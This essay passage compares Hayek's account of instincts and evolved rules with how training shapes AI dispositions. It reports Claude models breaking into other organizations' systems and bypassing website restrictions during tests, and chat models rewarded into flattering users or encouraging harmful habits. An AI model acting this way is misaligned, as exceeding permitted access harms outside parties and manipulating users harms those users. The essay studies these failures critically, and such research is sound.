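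Shah and colleagues faced the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice when asked about shoplifting. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If the training included few harmful questions, the model could have learned a proxy goal of giving informative answers. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case training rewarded it. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right, even though they could ask one of the model's developers.

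Some of these explanations predict different behaviour. After the earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests, Anthropic edited the evidence the models had seen and reran them from points in the record to see whether clearer signs of a real target would stop them. If Claude did not submit a form when the site was obviously real, a mistaken belief would better explain why it had submitted the form before. But reruns cannot distinguish a proxy goal from a faulty reward, because both lead to the same behaviour after training. Distinguishing them requires records of how training scored models that stopped at a restriction and models that found a way around it. Even with access to its own training, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the most worrying of the earlier incidents. The October actions may therefore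 be a case of goal misgeneralization, but the evidence for the other explanations is about as good.

Anthropic could respond without first determining why Claude bypassed site limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like the white borders on solar panels, this removes the opportunity for harm without changing the disposition.

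## Later rules over earlier dispositions, in people and in AI systems

Hayek argues that learned rules restrain the older instincts of the small band without removing them. In *The Fatal Conceit* he adds that people have trouble telling the two apart in themselves. They come to obey learned rules almost as unconsciously as instincts (p. 17), and may notice a rule only as a vague distaste for some kind of action (p. 13).

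Developers also shape language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. If later training only restrains earlier dispositions, a model may behave well while the restraint holds and then revert.

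The first stages are quite different, though. The instincts Hayek describes are drives with particular aims, such as feeding the band. A language model first learns to continue text, much of it written by people who already lived under market rules, so it absorbs ideas about solidarity and contracts at the same time. Simpler systems that start with a definite goal and then get another allow a cleaner test of whether early dispositions last.

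### Maze agents with one goal or two

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent saw the maze as an image, gained 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each move that did not reach it. The researchers first trained twelve agents, one on each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

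They tested these 108 agents on choices between two objects. The 24 objects, some with a colour or shape the agents had never met, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent ran 100 mazes per pair. Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, so they might well have wandered or picked at random.

The agents' preferences were mostly coherent. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using the formula that ranks chess players, in which the gap between two scores determines the odds. If an agent picks crosses over rings 76% of the time and rings over diamonds 76% of the time, the formula predicts that it will pick crosses over diamonds 91% of the time. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to correctly predict the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger group of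 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither had been rewarded since the first stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one stayed weak. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek a different red object had a stronger preference for red after training on red crosses, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

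Brown and Young explain these effects with a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The method gives each colour and shape a number, and an object's value is the sum of its two numbers. Training on a goal raises the numbers for its colour and shape until the goal's value is high enough for the agent to pursue it reliably. The next stage of training starts from those numbers.

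Suppose all features start at zero, and training on a goal raises the values of its two features equally until they total 8. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 4 each. A red cross is then already worth 4, so training on it next adds only 2 to red and 2 to cross, leaving red at 6, diamond at 4 and cross at 2. Training on the red cross alone would have brought cross to 4. Reversing the two stages would leave cross at 4 and diamond at 2. If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end up at 4 in either order. Brown and Young's agents showed the same pattern, with strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

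The full method is more complicated, because the values of some features rise faster than others (shapes mostly faster than colours, and crosses fastest) and training on one feature can change the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when the researchers excluded mazes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77% and 72%. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method, so the set of goals an agent had trained on mattered far more than their order.

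In this arithmetic, the old goal persists because the second stage contains no diamonds, so nothing pushes diamond's value down from 4. In Hayek's account, by contrast, the learned rules are mostly prohibitions, and the instincts survive even though the rules oppose them every day. A closer test of his account would put diamonds in the second set of mazes and penalize the agent for taking them. The experiments also used only one kind of network and one training run per sequence, and Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

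### Safety training before and after helpfulness training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained language models in two stages with conflicting aims. The models worked as agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another model scored their safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of a diabetes drug but does not say how much. Before either stage of training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

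Plaut expected helpfulness training to erode safety. He compared models trained on safety and then on helpfulness with models that had only one kind of training. On average, the models with both kept 84% of the safety-score advantage that safety-only models had over helpfulness-only models. This average was the same at both training strengths he tried. For individual models, the figure ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

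Early dispositions do not always last, although they did in the mazes. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 11% of the helpfulness gains remained at one training strength and 4% at the other, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. So safety training largely prevailed whether it came first or last. The content of the training evidently mattered more than its order, though nobody knows why. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training was too weak, but he has not ruled that out.

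Training for helpfulness first and safety second is also the order that resembles Hayek's account, in which a later rule restrains an urge to act. In Plaut's models, the later training removed nearly all the measured effect of the earlier training, while Hayek thought the rules of the market overrode earlier dispositions much less completely.

All four models had already received safety training from their developers, but they still scored poorly on safety in these tasks. That training may have taught them to refuse harmful requests in a conversation, which is little help when the request is harmless and a detail is missing. Plaut also measured persistence on the same kind of task that the study used for training. The study covers one benchmark and four fairly small models (7 to 14 billion parameters).

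### Corrections that lapse in other contexts

A disposition that no longer shows up on a test may still be there. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained models on examples of bad work, which made them behave badly on unrelated questions too. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour made the bad behaviour all but disappear on standard test questions. When the researchers changed the format of the questions to resemble the original bad examples, the bad behaviour came back in only about 0.4% of answers, but this was about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The behaviour had never appeared before the bad training.

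The correction greatly reduced bad behaviour even in the format that brought some of it back, but it was less complete than the standard test suggested. The contrast was much sharper when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single stage. Those models showed almost no bad behaviour on the standard questions but misbehaved often in the other format.

Hayek describes a similar case, in which old instincts resurface in employees of large organizations. But he wants people to behave differently in families and in markets, as long as they recognize which they are in. The models, by contrast, changed their behaviour in response to a superficial feature of the question that had nothing to do with whether bad behaviour was appropriate.

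Context can also determine whether safety training holds up when a model is later rewarded for doing harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rewarded 11 chat models of different sizes for pleasing simulated users. Half of the users were easy to exploit because they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit or flattered their political views. The researchers measured how much worse the models treated these users than the others. The reward itself was partly at fault, so this is not a pure case of goal misgeneralization.

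When the chatbot had the role of a therapist, larger models did less harm (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84). Larger models did more harm when the chatbot was a general assistant giving advice (+0.81), and also on political questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Giving the assistant the role of a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm, but the pattern came close to the original therapy result only when they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and made both groups of users write in the same style. Larger models seem better both at acting on a clear reason for caution and at picking up hints about what someone wants to hear.

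The therapy setting also shows how earlier training can protect a model. The models learned only from their own replies, so if a model hardly ever encouraged a harmful habit, the reward had little harmful behavior to strengthen. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models, and Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training for the less harmful behavior of larger chat models. They ran this comparison only in the therapy setting, so the results show that the effect of size reversed between settings, but not that the effect of safety training did. Whatever protection safety training gave larger models in therapy did not carry over to advice and politics.

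### Who sets the standard and who can retrain

When an agent ran past the coin in CoinRun, its designers could call this a failure because they had decided what the agent was for. Nobody decided what human instincts are for. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, Hayek judges learned rules by the number of people they support, and a voter who wants fair shares may reject both standards. Mismatch is easier to repair when a designer can say what the system should have done. But designers can also introduce failures by rewarding something they did not want, as happened with the ratings from simulated users.

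Developers can also retrain a model, which is probably the biggest difference between AI systems and people. They can return to a saved copy from before a fault appeared, change one thing and compare the results. A society can teach its children new rules, but it can't retrain their instincts, so it has to restrain those instincts or change the environment. Retraining makes repair far easier in AI systems, though experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that a repair can look complete when it isn't.

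Developers may also be able to predict how far the effects of retraining will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. When the researchers plotted the rate on the original subject against the rate on others, using a suitable scale, models of different sizes and makers fell close to the same line. The line was less reliable for models that the researchers had left out when they fitted it. Adjusting only the last three of a model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text, made unsafe advice spread less for the same amount of learning on the original subject. The study measured how faults spread, and corrections may spread differently.

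### How fast each layer changes

The mismatch Hayek describes exists because learned rules changed faster than instincts could. Yet he also says that the extended order took perhaps hundreds of thousands of years to develop (p. 16), and that some changes in the human body occurred because they helped people take advantage of culture (p. 17). If bodies had time to adapt to culture, some instincts presumably did too. The gap between instincts and learned rules may therefore be smaller than his argument suggests.

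No part of an AI system has to change slowly. Earlier and later training can adjust the same network in much the same way, and in the mazes both stages were equally long. An old disposition can survive in an AI system simply because later training didn't address it, and more training might remove it quickly.

A model's environment can change much faster than a band of foragers' ever did. A company can connect a chat model to a hospital's records in an afternoon, and if the model's parameters stay fixed after release, it keeps the same dispositions. This speed makes mismatch more likely in AI systems, but also quicker to repair once someone notices it.

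### Whether anyone feels the conflict

Hayek writes that the constraints on small-group practices "are hated" (p. 13). This resentment is useful because it warns people that a rule frustrates some disposition before anyone acts on that disposition. But it doesn't show whether the rule or the disposition is at fault, and people who hate a useful rule may vote to abolish it.

None of these experiments tested whether a model feels anything. A maze agent that still values diamonds goes straight to the red cross when there are no diamonds, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the old goal. Three of the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, treated both groups of users equally at the start. They then diverged under the same rewards, and the 4-billion-parameter model ended up doing more harm than much smaller models.

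Without something like resentment, a mismatch is harder to notice and so harder to repair in time. The lack of resentment may also remove one threat to the later rules, since no grievance builds up against them. But a system can work around a rule without resenting it. Claude got past restrictions on real websites simply because they kept it from finishing a task.

### Rules that nobody designed

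Hayek argues that the learned rules came from selection among groups, not from design, and writes that "these constraints selected us" (p. 14). A later layer in an AI system is partly designed and partly selected. Developers choose the purpose of each stage of training and collect examples to suit it, but the training procedure strengthens whatever dispositions fit the examples, and these may not be the ones the developers intended.

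Developers can prepare a model for an environment that does not exist yet, while selection among groups can act only after some groups have done worse than others. Developers who know that a model will soon handle medical records, for example, can write lessons about missing doses before any patient is at risk. But they prepare a model only for the situations they think of, and Plaut's four models came with safety training that did not prepare them for his tasks.

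Deliberate design can also fail to produce the intended behavior in a familiar environment. Plaut trained some models for safety and helpfulness together, using data that included agents good at both. These models again gained safety roughly in proportion to the helpfulness they lost, perhaps because he had fewer suitable examples for this training. Design makes mismatch easier to repair because someone knows what the rule was meant to do, but these results give little reason to think design makes mismatch rarer.

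### Varied people and identical copies

Hayek thought that genetic evolution had given people a wide variety of characteristics suited to different surroundings (p. 18), and that families pass on many different traditions (p. 23). When conditions change, some people will probably cope better than others, and the rest can imitate them. He counts the capacity to imitate among the most important instincts because it helped learned rules partly displace other instincts. Similarly, a language model's first stage of training gives it the command of language that later training relies on.

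Copies of one model have the same dispositions. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of misjudging any new situation, independently of each other. About 50 will misjudge each situation, and the other 950 can correct them. If 1,000 copies of a model always respond alike and misjudge 5% of new situations, all 1,000 will be wrong in those situations. The average number of errors per situation is 50 in both cases, but when the copies are wrong, none of them can notice the mistake or set a better example.

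In practice, human populations and copies of a language model differ less than this. Hayek thought people share their instincts, so he feared that millions of voters could make the same mistake at once. Copies of a language model vary in their answers because developers usually build some randomness into the choice of words. But even a rare fault produces many bad answers when one model has many users. At the 0.4% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found, a million questions in the wrong format would produce about 4,000 bad answers.

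If an AI system has a mismatch, using many copies of it makes a widespread failure more likely, though it doesn't make a mismatch more likely in any one copy. It also makes repair much easier, because a developer who finds a correction that works can install it in every copy, whereas people have to learn a new rule one by one, and their children have to learn it again.

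## Does survival in the past justify trust in an evolved order?

People often defend a rule by pointing to its age. If a custom has lasted for centuries, they reason, it must do some good, even if nobody can say what. The evolved-order argument turns this thought into an inference from a rule's survival to a presumption in its favour. In full, it goes like this:

- The rules that survived served the groups that kept them.
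- These rules hold knowledge that nobody can state, because they grew out of many generations of trial and error.
- Present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that made the rules useful.
- Reformers know less about a rule's effects than trial and error has built into it.
- Therefore the burden of proof lies on anyone who wants to change a surviving rule.

Past survival justifies trust in an evolved order only if present conditions resemble those in which it survived, a premise that people who use the argument seldom state. Suppose a village has always stored its grain on a hill an hour's walk away because the river used to flood the valley. Nobody remembers the floods, and a new dam upstream now prevents them. The custom now wastes two hours a day, even though it once served the village and holds forgotten knowledge, and even though a newcomer who calls it pointless knows less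 than the villagers' ancestors did.

Hayek denies that past survival justifies trust in instincts, which he calls "anachronistic" (*The Fatal Conceit*, p. 20). If survival alone created a presumption of trust, the presumption would be much stronger for instincts than for traditions, because instincts are so much older. But if a changed environment can make an instinct that old unreliable, it can make a tradition unreliable too.

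Hayek could answer that the rules of the market formed among people who traded with strangers, as people still do. This is a good reason to trust contract law further than band solidarity when buying a car. But it depends on the similarity of the two situations, not on the age of the rule, and somebody has to check that similarity for each rule. For example, the Mediterranean traders whom he credits with the first secure private property (p. 29) never had to decide who should own a radio frequency or a gene sequence.

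### What Hayek claims for evolved rules

Hayek's own claims are more modest than the argument people often draw from him. He says it would be wrong to conclude from evolution alone that surviving rules are "always or necessarily" good for the survival and growth of the people who follow them (p. 20). He says economic analysis has to show that they are, partly because rulers have often interfered with the process by force. He describes all evolution as adaptation to unforeseeable events (p. 25). He also denies that survival makes a tradition good (p. 27), replying to Bertrand Russell's objection that if evolutionary ethics were sound, we ought not to care what course evolution takes, since whatever it produced would be best.

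Hayek comes closest to stating the missing premise in a 1967 essay, "Notes on the Evolution of Systems of Rules of Conduct". He says there that the same rule may be beneficial in some circumstances and harmful in others, and that its effect also depends on which other rules people follow. In a 1960 passage that Caldwell quotes, he calls habits, tools and institutions "adaptations to past experience".

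Yet Hayek also writes that an understanding of cultural evolution gives established rules the benefit of the doubt and puts the burden of proof on reformers (p. 20). This is hard to reconcile with his remark about unforeseeable events. If nobody could have foreseen an event and nothing like it had happened before, selection can't have favoured a rule for coping with it, and any rule that helps does so by luck or because it is very general.

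Some scholars doubt that Hayek wrote all of this himself. A reader's comment on *More Fatal Conceits*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes Caldwell's view that the book was written more by its editor, Bartley, than by Hayek. But Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, finds the same qualifications in Hayek's much earlier works. In 1960 Hayek wrote that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and in 1973 that some rules in a body of evolved law may be very bad, so that whole sections of it may need revision.

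### Survival against which rivals

Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, points out that Hayek's claim that competition among rules leads to the survival of the successful is a tautology unless "successful" means something other than "surviving". He compares cultural evolution to a tennis tournament. Someone who knows the rules of tennis can predict roughly which skills the last players will have, but someone who knows only that there is a tournament cannot. Similarly, the surviving rules will probably suit a group's members if groups compete by attracting people who are free to leave, but will be good for armies if groups compete by conquest.

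Vanberg thinks Hayek's theory makes sense only as the conditional claim that selection among rules gives good results under suitable constraints. Hayek plainly thought this about markets, which he said need laws against violence and fraud. But he never spelled out the constraints on cultural evolution, so Vanberg has to reconstruct them. If the reconstruction is right, someone who wants to rely on an evolved rule has to know something about the conditions under which it prevailed over other rules.

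Survival is also better evidence that a rule is useful when the rivals are strong. Suppose that half of all new rules are useful and half are harmful, and that 90% of useful rules last a century. If strong rivals eliminate most harmful rules, so that only 30% of them last, then 45 useful and 15 harmful rules survive out of every 100 new ones, and 75% of the survivors are useful. If rivals are weak and 80% of harmful rules last, then 45 useful and 40 harmful rules survive. Only 53% of the survivors are then useful, barely more than the 50% of new rules that were useful at the start.

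A changed environment weakens the inference further, even where rivals were strong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the conditions that mattered still hold, and that if they don't, a rule's past usefulness is no evidence about whether it is useful now. The chance that a surviving rule is useful today is then 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%, or 60%. That still favors keeping the rule, but modest evidence for a reform would outweigh it.

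*The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review of Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit*, notes that where competing groups are equally weak, rules that make most people worse off can last for hundreds or thousands of years. Hayek himself gives a historical example. He says that Egyptian law treated property as individual and inviolable at the end of the third dynasty, that this had begun to decay by the fifth, and that the state socialism of the eighteenth dynasty then prevailed for two thousand years (p. 33). A system he considered stagnant thus lasted several times longer than any modern market economy has. He reasonably blames powerful governments for such cases, but if he is right, the survival of a rule may show only how powerful its enforcers were.

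### Whether groups are what selection acts on

Hayek's argument depends on selection acting on whole groups, because many of his rules disadvantage the people who follow them and benefit everyone around them. According to Caldwell, critics usually object that group selection doesn't fit Hayek's own method of explaining social facts by the choices of individuals, and that biologists have discredited it for reasons that also apply to societies.

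The main difficulty is free riding. Imagine a group of 100 people with a rule of honest dealing. Each person who follows the rule gives up 1 unit and provides 0.03 to everyone in the group, themselves included. If everyone follows it, each person receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2, while people in a group without the rule gain nothing. But if one person cheats, that person receives 0.03 from each of the other 99 and gives up nothing, for a gain of 2.97, while each honest member gains only 1.97. A cheat therefore does better than the honest members of the same group, even though honest groups do better than groups without the rule. Honesty spreads only if honest groups grow or attract imitators faster than cheats multiply within them, or if people can make cheating the worse choice by punishing cheats without losing much themselves.

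Specialists still disagree about how often this happens. In *Classical Liberalism's Evolutionary Foundations Reconsidered*, Montanye (2024) argues that Hayek's explanation fails because it relies on group selection and because it can't explain why politics has drifted away from liberal principles since they took hold. In *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, Perote-Peña (2025) argues, by contrast, that the past two decades of research on cultural group selection have vindicated Hayek to a surprising degree. But he warns that treating inherited traditions as legitimate because selection produced them could justify conservatism, much as people once used Darwinism to justify eugenics.

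Perote-Peña also notices a gap in Hayek's theory that doesn't depend on this dispute. A cultural trait can spread at a rate that doesn't depend on how its carriers fare. A chain letter spreads because it contains instructions to copy it, even though its readers don't benefit. Some rules may have lasted in the same way. *The Evolution of the Market* concludes more generally that success at replicating is not an adequate reason to leave something alone.

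Even if group selection works as Hayek describes, it may be unclear how the surviving rules helped the groups that followed them. He took the idea partly from A. M. Carr-Saunders, who wrote in 1922 that groups with more advantageous customs win out over their neighbours. But Hayek admits that Carr-Saunders meant customs that restrict population, whereas Hayek thought customs that increase it won out (p. 16). Someone who accepts that a rule survived by group selection could therefore still be wrong about which conditions it needs.

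### How a worse rule can last

Whitman argues that evolution would produce the best possible result only if it had unlimited time and a stable environment, and it has neither. A species adapting to a changing environment always lags behind it, and may also change the environment itself. Many critics have accused Hayek of believing, like Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, that the institutions that survive are the best possible. Whitman agrees that this view is false but denies that Hayek held it.

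A rule's success can also remove the conditions the rule depended on. If a village lets anyone fish as much as they like, ten boats may feed it well, and the village grows. When there are a hundred boats, fishing under the same rule empties the bay, even though nothing outside the village has changed.

Whitman describes several ways biological traits persist without being useful, and finds likely parallels in culture. The human appendix has outlived whatever function it had for our ancestors. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a harmful one can spread along with a useful neighbour. Hayek thought magical beliefs had helped preserve useful customs whose benefits nobody could see. Whitman adds that such beliefs may therefore persist even if they hold back better knowledge of nature. When traits, beliefs or customs are passed on together, their survival is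 evidence for the bundle as a whole but only weak evidence for any one part.

An inferior rule can also persist because nobody gains by being the first to abandon it. In a passage that Whitman quotes from *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, Vanberg (1986) argues that once a group has settled on a rule for coordinating, we can't assume any spontaneous process will move it to a better one. Suppose traders meet in pairs and use either an old system of weights or a new one. Two traders who both use the old system gain 2 each, two who both use the new one gain 3 each, and a mismatched pair can't agree and gains nothing. If a share *q* of traders has switched, a trader can expect 3*q* from the new system and 2(1 − *q*) from the old, so the new system is better only when *q* is above 40%. Below that share, anyone who switches is worse off, so the old weights can last indefinitely even though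 everybody would prefer the new ones.

Some changes have to be organized because they only work if everyone makes them at once. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single day. A gradual switch, with drivers imitating one another, would have caused fatal collisions. Whitman concludes that evolution alone can't support Hayek's general preference for piecemeal reform. He thinks the preference is justified instead because people who have lived under one set of rules know little about how a very different set would work. This is a good reason for caution about redesigning a society, but a much weaker one when a neighboring country already uses the alternative, as Norway did with driving on the right.

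Denis, in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, replies to Whitman that the passages he cites, read in context, confirm that Hayek was Panglossian. Denis connects Hayek's mistaken reliance on group selection with a policy of laissez-faire. Whitman seems to be right that Hayek was not Panglossian, since Hayek wanted to revise whole sections of the law and add a minimum income, which he would not have wanted if he thought surviving law was the best possible. But someone can reject Pangloss's view and still give old rules too much credit. Hayek's presumption in their favour is much weaker than Pangloss's optimism, but it still depends on the premise that conditions have stayed similar.

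### Replies on Hayek's behalf

In Hayek's account, an evolved order keeps changing after it forms. He calls competition a procedure of discovery that led people "unwittingly to respond to novel situations" (p. 19). Prices do work this way, as when higher wages drew the welder to the port.

The rules behind the prices change much more slowly. Hayek himself says that the authorities who enforced them generally resisted change, and that enforcing a newly learned rule sometimes blocked the next improvement (p. 20). Competition also responds only to costs that the rules make somebody pay. Vanberg quotes Hayek's 1944 condition that an owner should suffer all the damage his property causes. If a factory doesn't have to pay for its smoke, a slightly cheaper dirty process will drive out a clean one, and the order will adapt quickly in the wrong direction.

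Another reply is that Hayek's learned rules are abstract. An instinct to share meat concerns meat and the people nearby, whereas a rule to keep contracts applies equally to flint axes and software. Hayek describes cultural evolution as a move from common concrete ends to general rules that serve no particular end (p. 31). Such rules should survive many more changes than an instinct can, especially changes in what people make and want.

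But a general rule can still go wrong in a case that nobody imagined. An old common law doctrine held that whoever owned land also owned the air above it, all the way up. This did no harm until there were aircraft, when it would have made every flight a trespass against thousands of landowners. In 1946 the United States Supreme Court declared that the doctrine had no place in the modern world, although it still held that the government owed compensation to a farmer whose chickens had died in panic under low-flying bombers. The rest of property law adapted well to aviation, but only because judges overruled a part of it that had lasted for centuries.

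Hayek's defenders can also point out that culture changes far faster than genes, because people can learn from anyone and not only from their parents (p. 25). Traditions should therefore lag behind the environment less than instincts do, but whether they keep up depends on how fast the environment changes. Suppose a society takes 100 years to replace an outdated rule. If conditions change every 500 years, its rules are out of date a fifth of the time, and if they change every 50 years, it never catches up. Fast learning also leaves less time for testing. A rule adopted ten years ago may fit present conditions but has passed hardly any tests, while a rule a thousand years old has passed many, perhaps under conditions that no longer exist.

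These replies are convincing about gradual or repeated change. If drought comes once in a generation, groups that store water will do better than groups that don't, and others can copy them. When an event has never happened before, no group has yet done better by being prepared for it, and if it strikes every group at once, there may be nobody left to copy. At most, having many different groups makes it more likely that one of them will happen to be prepared.

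### Hanson on drift in a single world culture

Hanson challenges Hayek by pointing out that cultural evolution has also produced societies that suppressed markets, governments that hindered them, and the modern enthusiasm for socialism. He asks why, if evolved rules deserve the benefit of the doubt, the drift towards more government doesn't deserve it too. He concludes that Hayek is really relying on economic theory and the observation that markets go with wealth and growth. Hanson is right about Hayek's case against socialism, which rests mainly on the argument about scattered knowledge.

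Hayek might answer that people today are especially easy to win over with appeals to old instincts and flattery about their powers of reason, but Hanson finds no argument for this in the book and offers his own on Overcoming Bias. Some features of a culture can vary only between large groups, and over the past few centuries our civilisation has had less variety in these features, weaker selection among them, and faster change in both culture and environment. Under these conditions a culture drifts. A harmful custom can spread because it is appealing, and there may be no rival group that does visibly better without it.

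Whitman makes a similar point about chance. Accidents matter more in a small population than in a large one, and if the whole world becomes one community, the population that group selection acts on has only one member.

Hanson's post gives no measurements of variety or selection, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis. National laws still differ a good deal, and people can compare their results. If he is right, though, a rule's survival over the past two or three centuries is poor evidence that it is useful. Older rules survived stronger selection, but in conditions less like ours.

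Hayek allows reason a larger role in changing traditions than his reputation suggests. He writes that it may examine, criticise and reject traditional institutions, cautiously and piece by piece (p. 8). He expected substantial changes in sexual morality because new factual knowledge had removed some of its foundations (p. 51). Hanson is more pessimistic. He thinks the usual styles of rational analysis have proved quite inadequate for changing morals while keeping a culture adaptive, and that doing better looks hard.

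One critic cited in *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) calls the theory fatalistic because the best advice it can offer is to wait and see. Waiting can also do harm, and *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* says that a society that evaluates a rule by argument may spare itself the very harmful test of group selection. Vanberg finds a more practical answer in Hayek's earlier work, where Hayek objects to any "exclusive, monopolistic power to experiment" but not to deliberate reform. People may design new rules as long as others remain free to try different ones and everyone can see the results. This approach gives no particular weight to a rule's age, but favours maintaining the conditions under which survival is informative.

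### AI default values as an evolved order

An AI system's default values are preferences that it shows after training but that nobody specified. For example, a chat model might consistently favour one kind of charity over another, though no developer considered the matter. One could argue that developers should hesitate to overrule such preferences, as Hayek would hesitate to overrule a custom, because nobody designed them or fully understands the process that produced them.

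The analogy has some merit. Language is one of Hayek's standard examples of spontaneous order, and a language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for their own purposes. It absorbs some knowledge that nobody could write down as a list of rules, such as how to break bad news to a stranger. In this sense one can call the model itself a spontaneous order.

But an order in Hayek's sense consists of people who keep responding to each other, and a trained model is closer to a record of how they once responded. A list of last year's prices also contains knowledge from millions of people, but a shopkeeper who used it today would soon run out of some goods and have too much of others. A model is also partly designed, and although it can look up new facts, its preferences don't change until someone retrains it.

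The premise that surviving rules served the groups that kept them has no clear counterpart in training, which strengthens whatever earns a good score. A default value that affects the score has passed a test, though perhaps the wrong one, as when simulated users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their bad habits. One that never affects the score is untested and may have come along with something useful, as Whitman's harmful gene did with a useful one.

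It also had few rivals. Within one training run, a disposition competes only with others the same network happens to produce, and a proxy can win because it had a larger share at the start, as in the mixtures of policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed. Selection between models is more like Hayek's competition, because companies lose customers if their models behave badly. But only a handful of companies train the leading models, they use much the same text, and they replace the models within months. Customers also punish only the faults they notice, and they have little reason to punish harm to others. These conditions are much closer to the invented case of weak rivals, where 53% of the surviving rules were useful, than to the case where 75% were.

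If a company keeps training a model on what happens in use, the training includes some real situations, and the assumption that past and present conditions are similar becomes more plausible for those. It fails for new uses. A preference that did no harm while a model answered questions about recipes may do a lot of harm once the model decides which patients to call back first, and its earlier success is no evidence that it won't.

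The claim that reformers know less than the process that produced what they want to change is weaker for AI models than for traditions. Developers can retrain a model and compare the results. This test is imperfect, because a correction may look complete when it isn't, but social reformers have nothing as good. There is therefore little reason to put the burden of proof on developers just because a model's default value was there first, though they should still give some evidence that their replacement is better.

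Hayek's objection to a monopoly on experiments applies to AI more easily than his respect for old rules does. If one company writes the values of a model that hundreds of millions of people consult, that company has something like the exclusive power he feared, however good its intentions. Leaving the model's defaults alone doesn't remove that power, because the same company's training produced them. Models with different values from different developers, and users who are free to switch between them, would help more.

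### Whether models have stable values at all

The comparison assumes that a model has default values that are stable from one occasion to the next, and researchers disputed this in 2025. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether one set of scores could account for the choices. The choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Some of the values were disturbing, and in some cases a model valued itself above some humans. The team concluded that developers should study and change these values, and in one experiment they reduced a model's political bias by training it towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

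Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell were much more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They examined studies that use survey questions to find out which culture's values a model shares, and found that the answers varied greatly with how the questions were presented. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its agreement on others. Small choices of method could therefore determine what a study appeared to show.

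The two results can both be true, since a model may answer one kind of question consistently and still answer differently when the same question is worded another way. The instability found by Khan and colleagues is the more serious problem for the evolved-order argument, because if a preference changes with the layout of a question, it's hard to say what training is supposed to have preserved. But stable preferences would not be enough to justify the argument's conclusion. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained also had coherent preferences, and some still valued diamonds long after diamonds stopped earning any reward.

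## When a disposition can be relied on in a new environment

In a band whose members never meet a stranger, "share with everyone" and "share with the people you know" lead to the same behaviour, so people with either disposition raise the same number of children. If their descendants move to a city, the two dispositions lead to different behaviour, but nothing that happened in the band can show which one they inherited.

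If two dispositions behave alike in every situation the shaping environment contains, selection on results can't favour either one. This is also why a correct reward can leave a proxy goal in place. The argument applies to genes, customs and trained networks, because it assumes only that selection works on results. More time in the same environment doesn't help, because both dispositions keep producing the same results.

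Guaranteeing how a disposition will work in a new environment requires an added assumption. People who defend a custom by its age assume, without saying so, that conditions have stayed similar. Engineers might assume that training settles on the simplest goal that fits the training data, and hope that this is the goal they intended.

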